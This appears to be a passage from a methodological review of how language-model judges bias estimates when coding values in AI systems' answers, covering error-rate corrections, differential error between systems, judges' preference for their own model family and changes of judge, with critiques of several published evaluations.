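estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in the other texts − judge's share in the human-labeled texts)

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary method. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so a judge that adds little information gets a weight near zero. The tuned method's 90% confidence intervals were 0.27–0.30 wide. Those of adjusted counts were 0.76–0.96 wide, so they excluded hardly any possible result. Adjusted counts are so imprecise here because they divide by *H* − *F*, which was only 0.14 to 0.46 for these judges. Dividing by numbers that small multiplies any sampling error two- to sevenfold.

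The judges seem to have added almost no precision. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human votes in each comparison would give intervals about 0.24–0.26 wide on their own. Correcting for a weak judge's errors can prevent a false conclusion, but it can't add information missing from the judge's labels.

Prediction-powered inference does not remove the need to label every group. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows algebraically that using another group's labels forces λ to equal 1 ÷ (*H* − *F*), which turns the method into an adjusted count. Fiedler recommends reporting *H* − *F* for each group, with its uncertainty, before using a shared correction. A clear difference between groups, including groups of answers from different AI systems, is a reason not to share a correction, but a small difference does not prove that sharing is safe.

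*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's error rates to test whether a system stays below a limit. In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to show that fewer than 10% of a chatbot's answers are hateful. People label 400 answers and find 20 hateful ones. The judge catches 16 of those 20 (*H* = 0.80) and wrongly marks 19 of the other 380 (*F* = 0.05). At these rates, if exactly 10% of a chatbot's answers were hateful, the judge would mark about 12.5% as hateful (0.05 + 0.75 × 0.10).

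Because *H* and *F* come from a small sample, the method lowers the cut-off for passing. If the judge labels 10,000 answers and the developer accepts a 5% risk of wrongly passing a chatbot at the limit, the cut-off is about 10.2%, which corresponds to a true share of 7.0%. The 400 human labels alone would allow a true share of up to 7.5%, so adding the judge's labels makes it harder for a good chatbot to pass. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge improves on human labels alone, and this invented judge does not meet it. In their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe answers, good judges did improve the test, but prediction-powered inference usually worked better. They describe tasks where human labelers disagree as an open problem, and labelers disagree on much of value coding.

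A judge's scores may still need correction even when they agree closely with people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated researchers who test for a difference between groups using a biased judge's raw scores. On five-point scales, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. A likely reason is that a precise judge makes few random errors, so even a small bias becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no labels, a higher kappa reduced the risk but never removed it.

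Arawjo provides corrected versions of nine common statistical tests and sets a minimum of 15 human labels. People must label a random sample of the texts, because a sample chosen for convenience may have a different error rate from the rest. Arawjo considers a judge worth using when the square of its correlation with human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor below 0.2. At 0.4, adding the judge helps about as much as having one and a half times as many human labels.

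That standard is hard to reach for rare values. If a value appears in 3% of sentences, a judge that finds 80% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the others has a squared correlation with the human labels of only about 0.24. Adding the judge's labels would then improve the estimate by at most as much as collecting roughly a third more human labels, however many texts the judge codes.

Some methods look for the groups on which a judge errs, so the researcher doesn't have to name them. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a numerical representation of each comparison to find where a judge's errors are systematic, and corrects them group by group. So far the method handles only choices between two answers, and its guarantees weaken for rare groups. Coding values would require a version for yes-or-no labels, which would have few positive examples to learn from when a value is rare.

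## Claims that compare AI systems by their coded values

Researchers often compare AI systems by counting the values in their answers, for example to report that one company's chatbot appeals to ethics more often than another's. But if the judge recognizes a value more easily in one system's answers, the counts can differ even when both systems express that value equally often.

In this invented example, systems X and Y each express concern for security in 20% of their answers. X states the concern openly, while Y implies it through the advice it gives. A strict judge and a lenient judge each code answers from both systems.

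| Judge | True positive rate for X | True positive rate for Y | False positive rate for both | Reported for X | Reported for Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 22% | 16% |
| Lenient | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 31% | 30% |

The strict judge's labels show a six-point gap between the two systems where none exists. With 1,000 answers from each system, that gap would be more than three standard errors from zero, and coding more answers would make it look more certain. The lenient judge's labels give almost the same share for both systems, but both are at least 10 points too high.

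The strict judge applies the same threshold to both systems. The threshold affects them unequally because X's open statements mostly lie far above it, while many of Y's implied ones lie close to it. This is differential error. If two systems have the same prevalence π, the false gap between them is

π(*H<sub>X</sub>* − *H<sub>Y</sub>*) + (1 − π)(*F<sub>X</sub>* − *F<sub>Y</sub>*)

For the strict judge, the gap between the reported shares is 0.20 × 0.30, or six points. Lowering its threshold would narrow the gap, but not as much as the table suggests. Under the simplest bell-curve model, a threshold low enough to give a false positive rate of 0.15 would raise the true positive rates to about 0.97 and 0.81, and the reported shares would be 31% and 28%. The lenient judge in the table must therefore also be better at recognizing implied concern.

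Whether the gap is false depends on the codebook. If only open statements count as expressing security, Y's true share is zero, and the real difference is 20 points, much larger than the strict judge's six-point gap.

### Values in Claude's conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet list the values the AI expressed in each conversation. The same model had produced 91% of the conversations in the main sample. Six reviewers checked the lists for 80 conversations and accepted 98.8% of the lists. They judged whether each list covered the values they would have named and whether the reasoning made sense, which is an easier test than coding the conversations independently. Huang and colleagues did not measure agreement between reviewers or repeat the counts with another company's model. They acknowledge that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness in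 Claude's answers, though it may also understand those answers better than another judge would.

A second prompt listed only the values that the AI stated outright. For a test conversation in which an AI shortened product titles for an online shop, the main prompt returned helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence, and the second returned nothing. Across the main sample, helpfulness (23.4%), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%) were the most common values under the main prompt. Under the second prompt, intellectual honesty (2.6%), harm prevention (0.9%) and epistemic humility (0.8%) were prominent instead. Part of this change comes from the second prompt's instruction to ignore the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant.

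Claude also stated its values more often when it resisted or redirected a user, so a strict judge would tend to find more ethical values in a system that often refuses requests than in one that acts on the same values without mentioning them.

The comparison between Claude and its users applies a different threshold to each. Huang and colleagues counted both stated and implied values for Claude, but only stated values for users, to protect their privacy. They found an average of 4.0 values per conversation for Claude and 1.48 for users, and note that the different rules help explain the gap.

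Huang and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus strongly supported users' values in 43.8% of conversations and strongly resisted them in 9.5%, compared with 27.8% and 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But people used Opus for different work, especially academic and creative writing. In creative writing alone, strong support was more common with Opus than in the main sample (58.7% against 40.2%), but strong resistance was less common (7.9% against 9.4%). In software development, both were less common with Opus. Their conclusion that Opus is more "values-laden" even on similar tasks therefore holds for support in creative writing but not for resistance.

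Judge error may also have widened the gap in support. The reviewers found that the judge often labeled a conversation as strong support just because the user had asked for persuasive text expressing certain values. If Opus users requested such text more often, the judge's false positive rate was higher for Opus. The published check of 80 conversations does not report results by model, so it cannot show whether the rate differed.

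### Consistency across opposed prompts

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) measured whether a model keeps the same position when prompts push it in opposite directions. It used about 115,000 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes sweatshops are a beneficial part of economic development. Google's Gemma-3-27B-it rated how far the two answers agreed, and *VAL-Bench* converted the ratings to a 0–100 scale. A pair scored 100 if the model refused both prompts and 50 if it refused only one.

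Anthropic's models scored between 55 and 69, and OpenAI's between 11 and 27. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and GPT-4o scored 25. Gupta and colleagues attribute much of the variation to refusals, but the scoring rule for refusals explains very little of the gap between the two companies' models. If pairs that contain a refusal are excluded, the averages calculated from the published figures are about 69 for Sonnet 4 and 71 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that refused most.

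Sonnet 4 also replied that it lacked information in 24% of its answers, compared with fewer than 1% for GPT-4o. Even if every pair with such a reply had scored 100, Sonnet 4's remaining pairs would average at least 52, about twice GPT-4o's score. These calculations are approximate because the judge missed some refusals.

To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues built pairs of answers designed to be either consistent or contradictory. Gemma gave the consistent pairs an average of 82 and the contradictory ones 8, while people who labeled 50 pairs of each kind gave them 99 and 3. Gemma's gap between the two kinds was therefore about a quarter smaller than people's. If Gemma made the same errors on both systems, the true gap between Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o would be about 60 points instead of 44.

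Other judges compressed the scale much more. In an early trial with a different prompt, Gemma gave the consistent pairs 56, Llama 3.3 gave them 32 and Mistral Large gave them 22. All three gave the contradictory pairs 8 or less. A true gap of 60 points between two systems would shrink to about 11 with Mistral as the judge, but their order would stay the same. Gupta and colleagues did not publish the ranking under a second judge.

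They also did not measure the judge's errors on each system, since other models had written the test pairs. But rewriting the test answers to be shorter and clearer raised their scores by only about four points, and reversing the order of the two answers typically changed a model's score by about two points. Effects of that size cannot explain the gap between Claude and GPT models, but they could easily change the order of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, whose scores are within three points of one another.

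### Twelve models and one judge

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* reports that Claude models favor ethical responsibility, Gemini models favor emotional depth, and OpenAI models favor efficiency. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve models compared, identified the values, and a program sorted them into 26 categories. The study reports no human check or second judge for these labels.

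The counts do not measure how common each value is, because the judge listed only the values that distinguished each model from the other eleven. A value that all twelve expressed would not be counted. The researchers also took the counts from 43,960 scenarios in which the models' answers differed strongly, and the differences are probably smaller in ordinary use. The same judge had scored the answers used to select these scenarios, and its prompt showed the model's name beside each answer. If the judge associates Claude with caution, it could have scored some answers partly by reputation.

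The study did use several judges to test something else, whether OpenAI's models follow OpenAI's published rules for their behavior. Of 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Combined with the published agreement rates, these figures show which way the judges disagreed.

| Pair of judges | Only the first flagged the answer | Only the second flagged it | Total disagreement |
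| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 | 22.5% | 9.9% | 32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.0% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 12.1% | 11.1% | 23.2% |

Claude flagged more answers than o3, but even if it had flagged them at o3's rate, the two judges would still have disagreed on at least 19.9% of answers. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same share of answers and disagreed about equally in both directions, so a difference in overall threshold explains hardly any of their disagreement.

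The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of the rules, and their examples support this. In one, a parent asked a model for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided it. o3 accepted the answer because it contained no false statements, while Claude rejected it as unreliable because it left out well-established theories. In another, Claude accepted an answer about how banks assess loans, but o3 rejected it because it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice.

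The rule for combining the judges' verdicts also changed the results. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time if two of the three judges had to flag an answer, and 49.4% of the time if one judge was enough.

### Political even-handedness

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares six models on 1,350 pairs of prompts about US politics. The prompts in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing positions, such as an essay in favor of each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally helpful. By this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of pairs, Grok 4 on 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94%, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%.

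A model that argues well for whichever side the user requests would score high on this measure but low on VAL-Bench, which rewards holding one position. Both measures broadly concern political and moral fairness, but they reward nearly opposite behavior. A claim that one system is "better aligned" therefore depends on the choice of measure as well as on how the answers are judged.

Anthropic repeated the judging on 250 prompts with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Opus on 94% of the even-handedness labels (kappa 0.76) and with GPT-5 on 92% (kappa 0.55), according to Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*. Raw agreement is a weak test here because the six published scores average about 90%, so a judge that called every pair even-handed would agree with Sonnet 4.5 almost as often as GPT-5 did. Anthropic reports that human raters agreed on 85% of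 labels in a similar task and concludes that the models were more consistent than people, but this consistency doesn't show that the models' labels were accurate.

The judges also scored how often the models acknowledged opposing views. As a judge, Sonnet 4.5 gives a probability that an answer does this, and the published results count the answer if that probability is at least 0.5. Anthropic had to lower the cut-off to 0.1 to match GPT-5's labels, an adjustment that the even-handedness scores did not need. The published shares, such as 46% for Opus 4.1 and 35% for Sonnet 4.5, would therefore be higher under a judge as lenient as GPT-5.

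In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the gap between the even-handedness results from the two judges, GPT-5 and Claude, was largest for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user asked. It also accepted pairs in which both answers were helpful but one argued its case much better. Claude rejected both kinds of pair. Anthropic suggests that the judges weigh parts of the instructions differently. If so, this is a real disagreement, and it mainly affects Llama 4's score.

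Judges can agree on an average of 92% of comparisons and still give one model very different scores. If each of the six models contributed 250 comparisons, the judges disagreed on about 120 of the 1,500. If half of those disagreements concerned Llama 4 and all shifted its score in the same direction, the score would change by 24 points.

Llama 4's last place is more certain than its exact score of 66%. The differences among the top four models are too small to interpret, and Anthropic treats those models as similar. GPT-5 scored five points below Sonnet 4.5. That gap is larger than sampling error, but it could depend on the judge or on the setup, because the Claude models ran with instructions that asked for even-handedness and GPT-5 ran without any standing instructions.

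### Preference for a judge's own family

Using Claude to compare Claude with its competitors raises a suspicion of favoritism. Favoritism is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated favoritism from differences in quality by having judges from four families of open models compare answers from all four. They used 194 prompts, six pairings of families and both orders of presentation, which gave 9,312 judgments. The answers from a judge's own family came from a different model, so no judge assessed its own answers.

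A family's support from a judge is its average result, where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and a tie as one half. If the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers, the pair counted as a tie. Support has three parts:

support = 0.5 + strength of the family's answers + extra support from this judge

Awuni and colleagues tested for favoritism by asking whether a family's answers received more support from their own family's judge than from the other three judges. The judges assessed the same answers, so the strength of the answers does not affect the comparison. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families would make a fair judge from the strongest family look biased, because that family's answers are stronger.

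The last column below is calculated from the published support figures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other judges | Corrected preference (points) | Uncorrected preference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |

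After the correction, Qwen and Yi have the same preference for their own families. Without it, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest.

The average preference of 6.7 points barely changed when Awuni and colleagues repeated the test with smaller judges running at higher numerical precision. Adjusting for which answer two human annotators preferred did not reduce the preference either, though the annotators agreed on only two thirds of the comparisons. Familiarity may be part of the cause, because text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, word for word, as text from other families. Accounting for predictability weakened the statistical link between family and support by 61%, but this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference.

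The estimates may also be too low. The judges reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and the resulting ties hide any preference on those pairs.

Family preference differs from a threshold because it depends on which judge is labeling which system. Subtracting a judge's average leniency does not remove the extra labels it gives only to its own family. In the example of X and Y, any judge with the same strictness and the same difficulty recognizing implied concern would put X ahead, no matter who developed the judge. With family preference, the favored system changes when a researcher switches to a judge from the other developer.

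Awuni and colleagues tested older open models and measured overall preferences, not value labels. It is unclear whether a Claude judge would find more honesty in Claude's answers than in other models' answers, or how much more. Judges also don't always favor their own family. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored Anthropic's systems lower than voters did. A preference of three to eight points could explain the five-point gap Anthropic reported between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, but not the gap between Claude and GPT models on VAL-Bench, because the judge there came from neither family.

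### When the judge changes

Developers regularly replace their models, so a study that tracks AI systems over several years will probably have to change judges. Suppose X and Y stay the same, but a researcher codes their answers with the strict judge one year and the lenient judge the next. Security appears to rise from 22% to 31% in X's answers and from 16% to 30% in Y's. The researcher would wrongly report that both systems became more concerned with security and that Y nearly caught up with X.

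Switching the judge of OpenAI's models from o3 to Claude Sonnet 4 could produce a false trend of a similar size, because it would raise the share of answers labeled problematic by 12.6 points on the same texts.

To connect the two periods, the researcher can have both judges code the same sample of old answers while the old judge is still available. The sample has to include answers from every system, because changing judges can raise some systems' figures more than others. If the researcher measured the nine-point increase on X's answers and subtracted it from both systems' new figures, Y would still appear to have risen from 16% to 21%. Saving the original answers matters as much as saving the labels, because a new judge needs the answers to code them again.

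Keeping the old judge avoids a sudden break but does not guarantee a valid trend. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score answers from ten models, including the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It warns that differences in expressive style could distort comparisons between models. The same problem can arise between versions of one system. If a new version implies values that the old one stated, a fixed judge's scores will show a decline.

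The study checks GPT-4o by correlating its scores with the models' own ratings on a values questionnaire, and the average correlation is 0.874. The correlation would be the same if GPT-4o scored all of one model's answers too low by the same amount, so it does not address the warning about style.

### Gaps that survive an imperfect judge

Some comparisons are still useful despite these problems, because a large gap between systems can remain detectable even with considerable coding error. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 to score chatbots in emotionally and ethically sensitive dialogues. The two judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the chatbots consistently. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, the model judge's ratings averaged 3.75 out of 5 and people's averaged 4.01, but both ranked the methods in the same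 order.

The false gap between X and Y is a weighted average of the difference between the judge's true positive rates for the two systems and the difference between its false positive rates. It therefore cannot exceed the larger of these differences. If a researcher can show that neither rate differs by more than 10 points between systems, a measured gap of 15 points means that the systems really differ in the reported direction, as long as the judge marks the value as present more often when it is present than when it is absent.

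The size of the real difference is still uncertain. A six-point gap would not pass this test for the strict judge, whose true positive rates differ by 30 points.

All four Claude models in VAL-Bench scored above all the OpenAI models, so a peculiarity of one model is unlikely to have caused the gap. But models from one developer often share a style, and a judge that misreads the style will make the same mistake on each of them. The four Claude results are therefore not independent, and their consistency is weaker support than it may seem.

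The most useful figures a comparative study can report are the judge's error rates for each system, measured on a random sample of that system's answers. Neither the judge nor the people who label the sample should know which system wrote each answer. Estimating the judge's true positive rate to within about 10 percentage points takes around 75 answers that express the value. That requires a sample of about 375 answers per system if 20% of answers express the value, and about 2,500 if 3% do.

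When that is too expensive, results from a second judge can partly substitute, if the study reports them separately for each system. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* did something similar by recomputing its results with each judge alone. An overall agreement rate is much less useful, as Llama 4's even-handedness score shows. At least one judge should come from a developer with no system in the comparison.

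Readers need the exact version of the judge model, the date, the full prompt and any cut-off. Without them, later researchers cannot tell whether the systems or the measurement changed. The codebook should specify whether implied values count. The study should also report each system's settings and how refusals were scored, since a refusal may be coded as expressing no value under one rule and a clear value under another.
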